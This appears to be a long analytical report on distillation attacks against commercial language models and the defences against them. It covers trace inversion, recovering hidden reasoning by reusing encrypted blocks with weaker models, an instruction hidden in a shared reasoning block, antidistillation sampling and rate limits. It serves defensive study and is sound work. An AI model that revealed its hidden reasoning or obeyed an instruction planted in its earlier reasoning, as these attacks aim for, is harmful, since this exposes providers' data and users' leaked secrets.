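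The rival then sends new problems to the commercial service, passes the service's answers and summaries through the inversion model, and trains the student on the result. The invented trace only has to lead sensibly from the problem to the answer, even if it differs from the teacher's real reasoning.

A summary can help a rival even when it reveals little. In one example from the paper, GPT-5.4 mini solves a problem about two vectors, and its summary describes a plan to "set the proportional relationship" and solve the equations. The inversion model still produces a long trace that sets up the equations and checks for other solutions.

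To compare invented traces with real ones, Zhang and colleagues first attacked DeepSeek's R1, an open model whose reasoning is visible. The surrogate was a much weaker model with 1.5 billion parameters, and the student was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. One of the tests was JEEBench, a set of hard problems in physics, chemistry and maths, on which the student scored 28.3% before training. Training on R1's real traces raised this to 43.7%, on traces rebuilt with summaries to 36.3%, and on traces rebuilt from answers alone to 29.7%. Traces rebuilt with summaries therefore produced about half the gain of real traces, and those rebuilt from answers alone produced about a tenth.

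They then attacked GPT-5.4 mini, whose reasoning is hidden, with 10,000 queries. These are the results for the same student. LiveCodeBench is a programming test, and all the inverted traces in the table used summaries:

| Training data | MATH500 | JEEBench | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2% | 28.3% | 28.9% |
| GPT-5.4 mini's answers | 68.4% | 27.6% | 0.8% |
| Its answers and summaries | 19.8% | 1.6% | 0.0% |
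| The weak surrogate's own traces | 63.2% | 19.7% | 22.9% |
| Traces inverted with the weak surrogate | 73.2% | 31.6% | 25.6% |
| R1's own traces | 72.2% | 43.7% | 33.2% |
| Traces inverted with R1 | 76.0% | 43.7% | 28.9% |
| GPT-5.4 mini itself, for comparison | 91.4% | 85.1% | 66.9% |

On JEEBench, the student model scored 28.3% before this training, 1.6% after training on answers and summaries, and 43.7% with trace inversion. This is the most dramatic comparison here but the least informative, because most of the gap between the two methods comes from how much training on answers and summaries lowered the student's score.

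A bigger doubt is that anyone can obtain R1's traces without using OpenAI's service. Training on them gave the student exactly the same JEEBench score as the inverted traces did, and a better score on programming. The inverted traces led by 3.8 points on MATH500, but with 500 problems a score near 75% has a standard error of about two points, so that lead could be chance. For the study's other student, Llama-3.1-8B, R1's traces gave better results than the inverted ones on both MATH500 and JEEBench.

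The results with the weak surrogate are better evidence that the attack takes something from GPT-5.4 mini. Training on the surrogate's own traces made the student worse. When trained on the inverted traces instead, the student scored 10 to 12 points higher on MATH500 and JEEBench. That was still only two or three points better than before training, and the student became slightly worse at programming.

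Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that R1 is about as strong as GPT-5.4 mini, and expect trace inversion to help most when the commercial model is far ahead of any surrogate the rival can use. That is plausible, but they didn't test this case, which is the one that worries the leading providers. The paper does show that hiding a model's reasoning doesn't guarantee protection against copying, because a rival who has only the answers can turn them into training data that works much better than the answers alone.

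The attack is also cheap. The 10,000 queries cost $173.28, or under two cents each. Going from 5,000 queries to 15,000 raised the student's score from 67.0% to 80.8% on MATH500 and from 38.8% to 44.5% on JEEBench. At the same price per query, matching the 1.2 million examples in the largest OpenThoughts collection would cost about $21,000. Querying a larger commercial model would cost more. Because the method does not use the reasoning the service shows, it also gets around antidistillation, which a later section explains.

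### How much of rivals' progress comes from copying

How much competitors have actually gained from a teacher model's text is a separate question from whether a student model can learn from it. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, calls unaddressed adversarial distillation "a strategic vulnerability for the U.S. AI ecosystem." According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), overseas laboratories have used it extensively to keep pace with American companies.

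Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* says that OpenAI accused DeepSeek of stealing its reasoning traces around the release of R1. It adds that fear of distillation is probably why Google's Gemini went from showing its reasoning to hiding it. Anthropic has accused Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, of distilling the cyber skills of leading US models. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* links this to Zhipu's GLM-5.3 model and reports that the company did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

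Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports that in July 2026 Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, denied having created Kimi K3 by distillation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the time that it was "too early" to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models. In September, OpenAI said that people associated with Moonshot were at the core of a July campaign to extract hidden reasoning.

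That campaign included 16,000 requests that followed an extraction pattern, though OpenAI described the attempts as "not necessarily successful". If all of them had worked, they would have produced about 6% as many traces as Griot and colleagues collected from one teacher. Tom's Hardware also cites an Anthropic report that Moonshot passed almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude in ten days, which is close to the number of traces Griot and colleagues collected. These volumes make large-scale copying credible, but we can't tell from them which replies went into a model or what difference they made.

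There are good reasons to doubt that copying explains most of Chinese laboratories' progress. They also do their own research, and reinforcement learning, which was used to train R1, can improve a model beyond what it learned from its teacher's outputs. When Zhang and colleagues tested R1, it scored slightly higher than GPT-5.4 mini on MATH500 and JEEBench and eight points higher on LiveCodeBench. OpenAI's accusation about how DeepSeek trained R1 weakens these results as evidence of independent work.

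In the tests on GPT-5.4 mini, the best student reached only about half its teacher's score on JEEBench. Results from a student with 7 billion parameters and 10,000 examples don't establish what a large laboratory could achieve with a far bigger model and more data. But a bigger model costs much more to build, and more of the finished product's ability then comes from the laboratory's own work.

To measure how much distillation contributed to a rival's progress, someone would have to train the same model with and without the copied data, and only the accused laboratories could do that for their own models. Everyone who has spoken publicly also has a stake in the answer. OpenAI and Anthropic have pressed the US government to act against distillation, as Semafor's *OpenAI’s Brockman says distillation is a technical problem* reports, and the accused companies have products to defend. The evidence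 supports the view that distillation saves rivals time and money, but it isn't enough to estimate how much of their progress distillation explains.

### Running the same comparison on a small student

A provider has its own hidden traces, so it can measure what they would be worth to a rival. It takes one small open model, makes several copies, and trains each on different data from the same prompts:

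| Training data for the student | What the score measures |
|---|---|
| None | The starting point |
| Traces from the best available open model | What a rival can get without the service |
| The service's answers | What the service gives away in any case |
| Its answers and summaries | What the summaries add if the rival uses them directly |
| Its answers and inverted traces | What a more skilled rival can get from the same text |
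| Its answers and full traces | What a rival could gain if the reasoning leaked |

The gap between the last row and the best of the three above it shows how much protection hiding the reasoning provides. If the open model's traces work as well as the full traces, hiding the reasoning protects little on that task, because a rival already has an equally good substitute. The provider should run the inversion with and without summaries to see whether the summaries are worth withholding too.

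The tasks should test the ability that the provider most wants to protect, since a mathematics test won't show whether a student model picks up hacking skills. The provider should also avoid benchmarks on which the student is already well practised. Zhang and colleagues suspect that Qwen had been optimised for MATH500, and training it on R1's answers lowered its MATH500 score from 71.2% to 61.0%.

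About 10,000 prompts are enough for a first run. With 2,000 test problems and scores near 75%, the difference between two students' scores has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so the test can detect a gap of three or four points. Repeating the training with 5,000 and 20,000 prompts shows whether the student is still improving as the rival collects more data. The provider should also repeat the most important comparison with a different random seed, because training runs vary.

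A provider should check a very low score before attributing it to a restriction. In one of the answer-only runs by Griot and colleagues, the smallest student scored 0.1% because it almost never stopped writing before the token limit. The provider should read a sample of outputs, count those that hit the limit, and try a gentler form of training if many do. Otherwise, a training failure will look like proof that a student can't learn from the answers.

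The provider should test each student model with one attempt per problem and, separately, with perhaps 32. The problems should require a written answer, because a student guessing at random among four options would almost certainly pick the right one at least once in 32 tries. If the budget allows, the provider can give the best two or three students the same reinforcement learning training and test them again.

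Testing with a small student will probably underestimate what a well-funded laboratory could do with the same data. The provider can train a second student several times larger to see whether the gap between summaries and full traces grows or shrinks with size. In the tests by Griot and colleagues, the gap between full traces and the milder compression was about two points for the smallest student and more than three for the two larger ones.

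## Hiding or altering the model's reasoning

A provider that doesn't want rivals to train on its model's reasoning can withhold the trace or alter it so that a model trained on it learns less. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google withhold the full trace of their commercial models and show callers a summary at most. Researchers have tested altering traces, known as antidistillation, mainly on small open models.

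Anthropic called transcripts of Claude's reasoning "the most valuable kind of data" for copying the model, according to the Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. But Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) found in *The Distillation Game* that student models also gained some ability from the reasoning summaries that commercial models provide.

### Why callers hold reasoning they cannot read

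A model behind an API usually retains nothing between requests, so each request has to include the conversation so far. Suppose a developer asks a model to fix a program. The model generates 5,000 tokens of reasoning, then stops because it needs to see a file. The developer's software sends the file in a new request. Without the earlier 5,000 tokens, the model would have to work out its plan again.

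All three companies hand that reasoning to the caller in encrypted blocks like those described earlier. Tom's Hardware explains that this saves them from having to store it on their own computers. Callers can leave the blocks out, but Anthropic's developer help page *Preserved thinking* warns that the model may then write many more tokens.

Encryption hides the reasoning from the caller but not from the model, which must read it as ordinary text to continue from it. The provider therefore needs another way to stop the model from repeating the reasoning.

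The provider must also control where a block can be used. It can attach a signature, a code calculated from the block with a secret key, which shows that the provider issued the block and that nobody has altered it. The signature shows which conversation, customer or model the block belongs to only if the provider includes those details in the calculation. Without them, the signature would still be valid if someone reused the block elsewhere.

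### The weakness reported in August 2026

Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues found in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* that the three providers accepted blocks outside the conversation that produced them. A block from a strong model also worked with a weaker model from the same provider. Providers train their strongest models to refuse to reveal their reasoning, but the weaker models had less effective safeguards. The team could therefore recover a strong model's reasoning through a weaker one, without having to get past the strong model's safeguards.

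An earlier report by Green showed in May 2026 that the blocks were portable. According to Panfilov and colleagues, the providers did not at first acknowledge that this affected security.

The team measured recovery on these models, using 120 competitive programming problems for each:

| Provider | Models |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.8 and 4.6; Sonnet 5, 4.6 and 4.5; Haiku 4.5 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna; GPT-5; GPT-5-mini; o4-mini |
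| Google | Gemini 3.5 Flash, 3.1 Pro, 3 Flash, 3.1 Flash Lite and Robotics 1.6 |

They compared the length of each recovered trace with the number of reasoning tokens billed. The median ratio was 1.00 for all three providers, and between 82% and 89% of traces were within 5% of the original length. A matching length doesn't prove that the wording was exact, but a loose retelling would rarely match so closely. The recovered traces were also about five times as long as the summaries that callers normally see. Two other papers, *EchoCoT* and *Hidden Thoughts Are Not Secret*, also report recovering hidden reasoning.

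The weakness also meant that a rival didn't have to query the strong model, because developers often publish logs of their work with AI agents, and these logs can contain encrypted blocks of reasoning. Panfilov and colleagues point out that someone else has already paid for that reasoning, and a provider watching its strongest model for copying would see nothing unusual.

The people who published those logs were exposed too. Panfilov and colleagues decoded 315,320 reasoning blocks from 6,708 public agent sessions and found 367 pieces of personal information and 182 credentials, including 62 API keys and 33 passwords. A password removed from the visible part of a log may still be in a reasoning block, which the log's owner can't read or edit. The team advises developers to delete the blocks before sharing a log and to treat any secrets in logs already shared as stolen.

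The researchers also found that reasoning sometimes contained dangerous details that the model had left out of its visible answer. An attacker could also hide an instruction inside a block in a shared session, and a model that resumed the session would treat the instruction as its own earlier thinking.

The team also used the recovered traces to look for signs of past copying. When they started the reasoning of Moonshot's Kimi K3 with part of a Claude Opus 4.8 trace, the rest of its reasoning and its answer became closer to Claude's style. They saw no comparable effect in other models, such as Inkling. This suggests that Kimi K3 was trained on Claude's output, but it doesn't show whether Moonshot extracted that output itself or found it in public data.

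The researchers reported the attacks to the three providers before publishing. All three acknowledged the report, and the attacks stopped working. The main fix was to include details of the conversation in the calculation that validates a block, so that the block works only in its original conversation and with the model that produced it.

### The campaign OpenAI disclosed in September

Attackers were already trying to extract hidden reasoning while the researchers were testing the weakness. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September 2026, describes activity that began in the first week of July. The 16,000 requests mentioned earlier came from more than 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, about four requests each. The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* reports that OpenAI found related prompts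 from a cluster of more than 15,000 users and had stopped the activity by 28 July.

In one method, the operators moved encrypted reasoning from one conversation to another and asked a model there to reveal it. They did not break the encryption or get into a database. Anthropic reported something similar in September. According to Tom's Hardware, the company said Moonshot had saved encrypted reasoning from Claude and later got Claude to turn it back into full traces in new sessions.

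OpenAI was unsure whether all the operators belonged to one group. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) notes that the company gave no hard evidence for linking parts of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot. Who ran the campaign matters less for the design of the service than the method they used. OpenAI confirmed that the method was real when outside researchers reported related weaknesses.

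OpenAI blocked a method that let someone with another user's encrypted reasoning recover its contents. It also added checks for streamed responses, which users receive while the model is still writing, to hold back text that might expose its reasoning. At the time of the disclosure, OpenAI still had to give models hosted by its partners the same protection as its own products and add further checks against attacks that use the output of tools.

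### OpenAI's test results

In November, OpenAI published results from its own tests of the new safeguards. Automated attackers tried to recover hidden reasoning and adapted their attempts as they went. IT之家's *OpenAI 公布反蒸馏防护进展*, a report by a Chinese technology news site, says that the averages cover six attacker models:

| Reasoning the attacker wanted | GPT-6 Astra, original safeguards | GPT-6.2 Astra, updated safeguards |
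|---|---|---|
| From an earlier request | 54.0% | 0.2% |
| From the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% |

The two rows need different defences. Reasoning from an earlier request comes back in a block, which the provider can refuse if something around it has changed. For GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, the API discards later reasoning if the caller edits an earlier message, and older models with weaker safeguards can't read the newer models' blocks. The current request has no returned block to check, so the provider has to rely on training the model to refuse and on classifiers that examine requests and answers, which a later section covers.

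If one attack means one request, 16,000 attempts to recover earlier reasoning would have produced about 8,600 traces at the old rate and 32 at the new one. For current reasoning, the totals would be about 3,700 and 144. These rates are averages over six attackers, including the weakest. Real attackers may do better by dropping the methods that fail and repeating the best one.

These are OpenAI's own measurements. The model and several safeguards also changed at the same time, so the comparison can't show how much each safeguard contributed.

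### What Anthropic checks when a block comes back

Anthropic now checks returned blocks in four ways, each of which closes a different route:

| Check | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| Signature | A caller invents or alters a block |
| Model | A model with weaker safeguards reads a stronger model's reasoning |
| Organisation | Someone uses blocks from a stolen or published log, or moves collected blocks to new accounts |
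| Preceding context | A caller changes the earlier conversation to make the model reveal the reasoning |

The last check compares the developer's instructions, the available tools and the earlier messages with those that produced the block. If they differ, the API returns an error. Developers can instead have the affected blocks removed, so the model answers without seeing them. If a block comes from an unrelated account, the API drops it without an error.

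The context and account checks don't cover every customer and model. Anthropic lists where they apply:

| Model | Context check, accounts created from 31 August 2026 | Context check, older accounts | Account check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Yes | No | Not listed |
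| Claude Opus 5.5 | Yes | No | Not listed |

Anthropic started with new accounts because it sees the most distillation-related abuse there. This spares established customers from changing their software, but it also makes old accounts more useful to attackers who can buy or steal them.

On 12 October, Anthropic estimated that classifiers, account bans and other measures had cut the number of reasoning tokens extracted in distillation attacks by 90% to 99%, according to The Straits Times.

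This estimate is also self-reported, and KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* points out that nobody has audited it. A company can count only the extraction it detects, so a method that escapes its detectors would make the reduction look larger than it is. Attackers may also have moved to other providers. Anthropic says it has not yet faced a highly sophisticated, persistent attempt to get past the new measures, so the estimate reflects how the measures performed against ordinary campaigns over a few weeks.

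### Testing whether hidden reasoning stays hidden

A provider can test its own service more precisely than outsiders can because it has the original traces. It can compare recovered text with the original and count a partial recovery as a partial success, instead of relying on length.

The test should cover each of Anthropic's four checks separately. The provider can collect blocks from its strongest model and resend them unchanged in another conversation, from another account, with each of its other models, and after editing the earlier messages. The service should reject or drop the block in every case, including when a cloud partner runs it. A service with 10 models has 90 combinations in which one model receives another's block, so this part is worth automating.

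Attacks on the current request need a separate test. The provider should report the best attacker's success rate as well as the average, and how many requests each attacker could make.

Storing reasoning on the provider's computers would avoid most of the problems with portable blocks, because callers would have nothing to copy, publish or return in the wrong place. But the provider would have to keep a large amount of customer data, and the model, which must still read the reasoning, could reveal it.

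### Choosing words that teach a student less

Antidistillation alters the text that callers can read. A model can usually solve a problem and explain the solution in many ways, and some are more useful than others for training a student model. The provider tries to make the more useful ones less likely without making the answers worse.

*Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) introduced the best-known method. The provider doesn't know which student model a rival will train, so it uses a small open model, the proxy student, as a stand-in. As the teacher model generates text, the method estimates how much training on each possible next token would help the proxy, then lowers the probability of the most helpful tokens.

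The estimate uses two gradients. One shows how changes to the proxy's parameters affect its loss on a set of test problems. The other shows how the same changes affect the log-probability of the text in question. The value of an output y to a prompt x is:

v(x, y) = −(gradient of the test loss) · (gradient of ln p(y | x))

The dot means multiplying the matching entries and adding the results. Suppose the proxy has only two parameters and the gradient of its test loss is (−2, 1). A continuation with the gradient (3, 1) has a value of −(−6 + 1) = 5. Training on it would reduce the loss and so help a student. A continuation with the gradient (−1, 2) has a value of −(2 + 2) = −4, and training on it would make the student worse. The method favours the second kind, as long as the teacher also assigns it a reasonably high probability.

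In a talk on *Antidistillation Sampling*, one of the researchers reported that the method cut a student's accuracy from 62% to about 45% when the teacher's accuracy was 80%. The paper compares the method with ordinary sampling at a higher temperature, which makes the choice of words more random. Raising the temperature also lowers the teacher's accuracy, so this is a fair test of whether the method does more than degrade the text.

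Trace rewriting changes the reasoning after the model finishes, to make it less useful for training. A provider can also fine-tune the teacher model so that its ordinary output misleads a student model trained on it. Allouah and colleagues note that trace rewriting could be combined with a method that acts during generation.

### The best move for each side

Allouah and colleagues describe the contest as a game. The teacher can make some outputs more or less likely, but has to stay close to its normal behaviour so that customers still get good answers. The student can't create new outputs, but it can give more weight to the useful ones. Each side has a limit on how far it may depart from the probabilities it starts with.

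If the value v of each output is known, the best responses are:

teacher: released(y | x) ∝ original(y | x) × e^(−λv(x, y))

student: training weight(y | x) ∝ released(y | x) × e^(ηv(x, y))

The sign ∝ means the results must be scaled to add up to one. λ (lambda) sets how strongly the teacher avoids useful outputs, and η (eta) sets how strongly the student favours them. Larger budgets allow larger values of both.

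Suppose the teacher can answer a question in three ways, and both λ and η are 1:

| Answer | Value v | Original probability | Released probability | Student's training weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full worked solution | 1.39 | 60% | 37.5% | 60% |
| Short solution | 0.69 | 30% | 37.5% | 30% |
| Rambling solution | 0 | 10% | 25% | 10% |

The teacher divides the first probability by four, because e^1.39 is about 4, and the second by two. This gives 15, 15 and 10, which total 40, so the released shares are 37.5%, 37.5% and 25%. The student multiplies by the same factors and recovers the original 60%, 30% and 10%.

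In this example, the student undoes the whole defence without sending another query. The only loss is a smaller effective sample, because uneven weights give some examples little influence. By the usual formula for weighted samples, 10,000 released answers would be equivalent to about 8,100 equally weighted ones. A real student has to estimate the values and may get them wrong, so it will usually recover only part of what the defence removed. A stronger defence also leaves fewer useful answers to weight more heavily.

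### Mixing in a weaker model

Calculating gradients for every token is slow, so Allouah and colleagues propose a cheaper measure of value, the gap between the teacher's log-probability and the proxy's:

v(x, y) = ln teacher(y | x) − ln proxy(y | x)

An output has a high value if the teacher considers it likely and the proxy doesn't, which suggests that it contains something the proxy hasn't learned. Putting this into the teacher's formula gives the product-of-experts rule:

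released(y | x) ∝ teacher(y | x)^(1−λ) × proxy(y | x)^λ

The service runs both models and combines their probabilities for each token. For example, the teacher might give "factor" an 80% chance of being the next word and "guess" a 20% chance, while the proxy gives them 20% and 80%. With λ = 0.5, the two words become equally likely. With λ = 0.65, "factor" falls to about 40%. If both models give the same probabilities, combining them changes nothing.

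The rule can reduce the teacher's accuracy because it favors a weaker model's choices where the two models disagree. The text stays fairly readable because the released words are usually plausible under both models.

### Results against students that adapt

Most tests of antidistillation use a passive student, which trains equally on everything it receives. Allouah and colleagues compared this with an adaptive student, which estimates the value of each trace during training and gives more weight to the better ones. The estimate requires a set of problems with known answers, but no further queries.

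The teacher was an open model with 7 billion parameters, and the proxy and the student were different models with 3 billion each. GSM8K contains school-level word problems, and MATH contains harder competition problems. The results are averages over three training runs:

| Test | Defence | Teacher accuracy | Passive student | Adaptive student | Generation time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | None | 87% | 57% | 57% | 1.0 times |
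| GSM8K | Antidistillation sampling | 82% | 34% | 52% | 2.9 times |
| GSM8K | Product of experts | 82% | 39% | 49% | 1.6 times |
| MATH | None | 62% | 15% | 15% | 1.0 times |
| MATH | Antidistillation sampling | 61% | 9% | 13% | 3.9 times |
| MATH | Product of experts | 60% | 9% | 13% | 2.3 times |

Against antidistillation sampling, the adaptive student's accuracy was about 50% higher in relative terms than the passive student's on both tests (52% versus 34% on GSM8K). Against the product-of-experts rule, the gain was 26% on GSM8K and 44% on MATH. Reweighting made almost no difference when the teacher had no defence, so the gains seem to come from working around the altered traces.

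Some of those traces are obviously useless. In one, the teacher starts on a problem about a spaceship and then repeats the word "raiding" over and over. Simple filtering can remove such traces, and it helped the passive student, but the adaptive student still did substantially better than a student that only filtered.

In the adaptive results, antidistillation sampling looks like a poor tradeoff on GSM8K because it lowers the teacher's accuracy by five points, as much as it lowers the student's. For honest users, the share of wrong answers rises from 13% to 18%. The product-of-experts rule lowers the student's accuracy by seven or eight points and the teacher's by about six. The difference between the two defences could be due to chance, so the stronger argument for the product-of-experts rule is that it takes much less time to run.

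Both defences look slightly better on MATH, because the teacher loses only one or two points. These results are also less certain. The passive student's score of 9% under the product-of-experts rule has a standard error of 2.9 points, which is most of the gap between its score and the adaptive student's.

These experiments can't show how much extra time a large commercial model would need. The proxy had nearly half as many parameters as the teacher, and the extra time should be proportionally smaller if the teacher is hundreds of times larger than the proxy. But a proxy that small relative to the teacher might poorly predict what would help train a rival's much stronger student.

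The leakage in the table is also a lower bound. A well-funded rival could choose better prompts, ask for several answers and rewrite the traces, none of which the adaptive student could do.

### Damage to readable traces

Providers usually show a model's reasoning so that people can check it, and a defence that makes the reasoning hard to follow defeats that purpose. In the talk on *Antidistillation Sampling*, the researcher said that the method's reasoning traces were mostly reasonable but contained strange insertions. The trace for one problem about middle school students' money included codes from a computer protocol. The researcher also expected that a rival could use filters to get around the defence.

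Allouah and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rate traces from 1 (no reasoning that a reader could check) to 5 (a reader could identify and check every step). The product-of-experts rule produced more high-scoring traces than antidistillation sampling on both tests and stayed much closer to the undefended teacher. They also found that trace rewriting can significantly reduce quality.

A model produced the ratings, so the team compared them with one person's ratings of 30 traces. The two differed by 0.4 points on average, which is reasonable agreement, but the check was small. A provider should ask its own users to find planted mistakes in altered and unaltered traces. If users find fewer mistakes in the altered traces, the provider may do better to hide the trace and publish a clear summary.

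### Stating what the attacker can spend

A defence can pass one test and fail another because the two assume different attackers. Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues show this for antidistillation sampling in *What does it mean to break a distillation defense?* (2026). They argue that every test should state the attacker's query budget, data budget and view of the interface.

The data budget limits how many examples the rival trains on, and is easy to confuse with the query budget. Suppose a defence makes 70% of traces useless. A rival with 10,000 prompts who requests one answer to each gets 3,000 useful traces. If the rival requests five answers to each prompt and can recognise a good one, the chance of getting at least one useful trace per prompt is 1 − 0.7^5, or 83%, which gives useful traces for about 8,300 prompts. The defence is much weaker in the second case, although the training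 set is at most 10,000 examples in both.

How well a defence works depends partly on whether the service returns full reasoning traces, summaries or only answers. A defence designed for full traces may do little on a service that already hides them. Even when traces are hidden, a rival may be able to rebuild the reasoning from the answer by trace inversion, as described earlier.

A provider choosing between hiding its model's reasoning and altering it should test both options by training two student models. One would train on answers and summaries, and the other on complete but altered traces. Both would get the same number of queries and the same freedom to filter, reweight or rebuild the data. The provider would then weigh the students' accuracy against how much each option harms honest users through wrong answers, longer waits and reasoning they can't check.

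## Setting rate limits and checking who holds the accounts

The July campaign that OpenAI disclosed averaged about four requests per user. A rate limit low enough to stop it would have stopped almost every honest customer too. Rate limits apply to each account separately, so they protect a service only if new accounts are hard to get.

### How a rate limit works

According to Anthropic's *Rate limits*, the company enforces its limits with a method called the token bucket. The tokens in the name are permits, not fragments of text. Each account has a bucket that refills with permits at a steady rate, up to a maximum. A request uses up a permit, and the service rejects requests when the bucket is empty. In a time t, an account can therefore send at most

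B + r × t

requests, where B is the size of the bucket and r is the refill rate. With a bucket of 10 and one new permit a second, a caller can send 10 requests at once, 70 in the first minute and 86,410 in a day. The bucket size matters for sudden bursts, which can overload a service. Someone copying a model cares about the refill rate, because it determines nearly all of the daily total.

Language models also need limits on text tokens, because a request may be as short as a greeting or as long as a book. OpenAI counts requests and tokens separately and blocks the caller at whichever limit is reached first. OpenAI's *Troubleshooting API rate limits and 429 errors* warns that a limit of 60 requests a minute may be enforced as one request a second, and that rejected requests still count. Both companies set limits for a whole organisation, so creating more access keys there does not raise an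 attacker's limits.

OpenAI's *Rate limits* also advises customers who reach a million input tokens a minute to increase their usage by at most 50% every 15 minutes. A caller who follows this advice can still go from one million to 40 million tokens a minute in about two and a half hours, so the advice protects OpenAI's computers more than its model.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic allow

These were the standard limits in November 2026 for OpenAI's Astra, Sol and Terra models and for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5:

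| Tier | How a customer qualifies | Requests per minute | Tokens per minute | Monthly cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Build | $5 of credit bought in total | 5,000 | 1 million | $500 |
| OpenAI Launch | $100 | 10,000 | 4 million | $5,000 |
| OpenAI Grow | $500 | 15,000 | 40 million | $200,000 |
| Anthropic Start | Usage history and account standing | 4,000 | 2 million in, 400,000 out | $500 |
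| Anthropic Build | Same | 10,000 | 5 million in, 1 million out | $1,000 |
| Anthropic Scale | Same | 13,000 | 10 million in, 2 million out | $200,000 |

Limits can also depend on the kind of customer. In December 2025, Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its cloud, gave enterprise customers a batch quota of 500 million tokens for GPT-4.1, compared with 30 million for customers with a monthly credit-card subscription.

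OpenAI says it sets rate limits to prevent abuse, share access fairly and manage the load on its computers. Its example of abuse is someone flooding the API with requests to overload it. Anthropic says its limits are meant to prevent misuse and accidental overspending, manage capacity and distribute access fairly. Neither company lists model copying as a reason, and limits of thousands of requests a minute do more to accommodate large customers than to hinder someone copying a model.

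Some rate limits only change what customers pay. OpenAI, for example, has described a system that lets customers who reach a limit continue on paid credits within the same request.

### Which attacks a limit slows down

Most of the attacks in earlier sections fit easily within an ordinary quota. This table shows how long they would take on one account, at a strict limit of 60 requests a minute and at the lowest paid OpenAI limit of 5,000:

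| Attack | Queries | At 60 a minute | At 5,000 a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test whether one record was in the training data, with shadow models already trained | 1 | 1 second | Under a second |
| Copy a two-class logistic model from its probabilities | 41 | 41 seconds | Under a second |
| Fool an image classifier that returns only labels | 1,000 | 17 minutes | 12 seconds |
| Collect answers for trace inversion | 10,000 | 2.8 hours | 2 minutes |
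| Copy a multi-class logistic model from its labels | 26,000 | 7.2 hours | 5 minutes |
| Recover a language model's last layer with logit bias but no logprobs | 1.5 billion | 48 years | 208 days |

Only the last attack takes long enough for a per-minute limit to matter much. The owner of a small classifier can do better with a monthly cap. Suppose honest customers of a credit-scoring service never need more than 2,000 predictions a month, and the owner sets the cap there. Someone copying the model from labels through one account would then need 13 months. The cap is useful here only because the service also withholds probabilities, which would let the copier finish on the first day with about 260 queries.

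### Sixteen million exchanges

In February 2026, Anthropic reported that three Chinese companies had made over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. One account sending 60 requests a minute would need about 185 days to send 16 million. If 24,000 accounts each sent one request a minute, they would finish in about 11 hours.

Spread evenly, the total is about 670 exchanges per account, or 22 a day over a month, which looks like an ordinary developer's usage. To make the campaign take a year, the provider would have to limit every account to fewer than two exchanges a day.

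Spending caps restrict a single account more than rate limits do, but they don't solve this problem either. Suppose each exchange has 1,000 tokens of input and 4,000 of output. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists prices of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, so each exchange would cost 21 cents and the whole campaign $3.4 million. A single organisation in OpenAI's highest standard tier could send that much text in about 33 hours under its token limit, but its $200,000 monthly spending cap would extend the campaign to 17 months. With 24,000 accounts, each would spend only $140, well below the $500 monthly cap of the lowest paid tier.

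### The disclosures of February 2026

Anthropic gave separate figures for each company:

| Company | Exchanges | Main targets | What Anthropic noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, and grading answers for reinforcement learning | Synchronised traffic and shared payment methods |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis and computer vision | Hundreds of accounts of varied types |
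| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use by AI agents | Nearly half the traffic moved to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release |

Some accounts were much more active than average. If "hundreds" means fewer than 1,000, Moonshot's accounts averaged at least 3,400 exchanges each, about five times the overall average.

Anthropic said it identified the companies with high confidence from network addresses, details attached to requests and, in some cases, evidence from industry partners. It traced some accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. That is stronger evidence than a network address alone, which may belong to a reseller with many unrelated customers. But Anthropic's post doesn't include the underlying records, so outsiders can't check its conclusions.

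None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the accusations. *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes much of the online reaction as sceptical. Commentators pointed to Anthropic's own disputes over training data, including its $1.5 billion settlement with authors. This is a fair criticism of Anthropic's consistency, but it doesn't affect whether the accounts were fraudulent.

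OpenAI had made similar accusations on 12 February in a letter to a US House committee on competition with China. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* quotes OpenAI's claim that Chinese firms used "networks of unauthorised resellers" to get around its controls. According to the letter, DeepSeek employees also wrote code to collect outputs automatically and hid the source of their requests by using third-party routers, services that forward requests to a model.

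On the same day, Google reported a campaign of over 100,000 prompts meant to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. At 60 requests a minute, one account could send that many in 28 hours.

### The advisory of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, the US government's NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. They call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy and believe the Chinese government probably knew about it.

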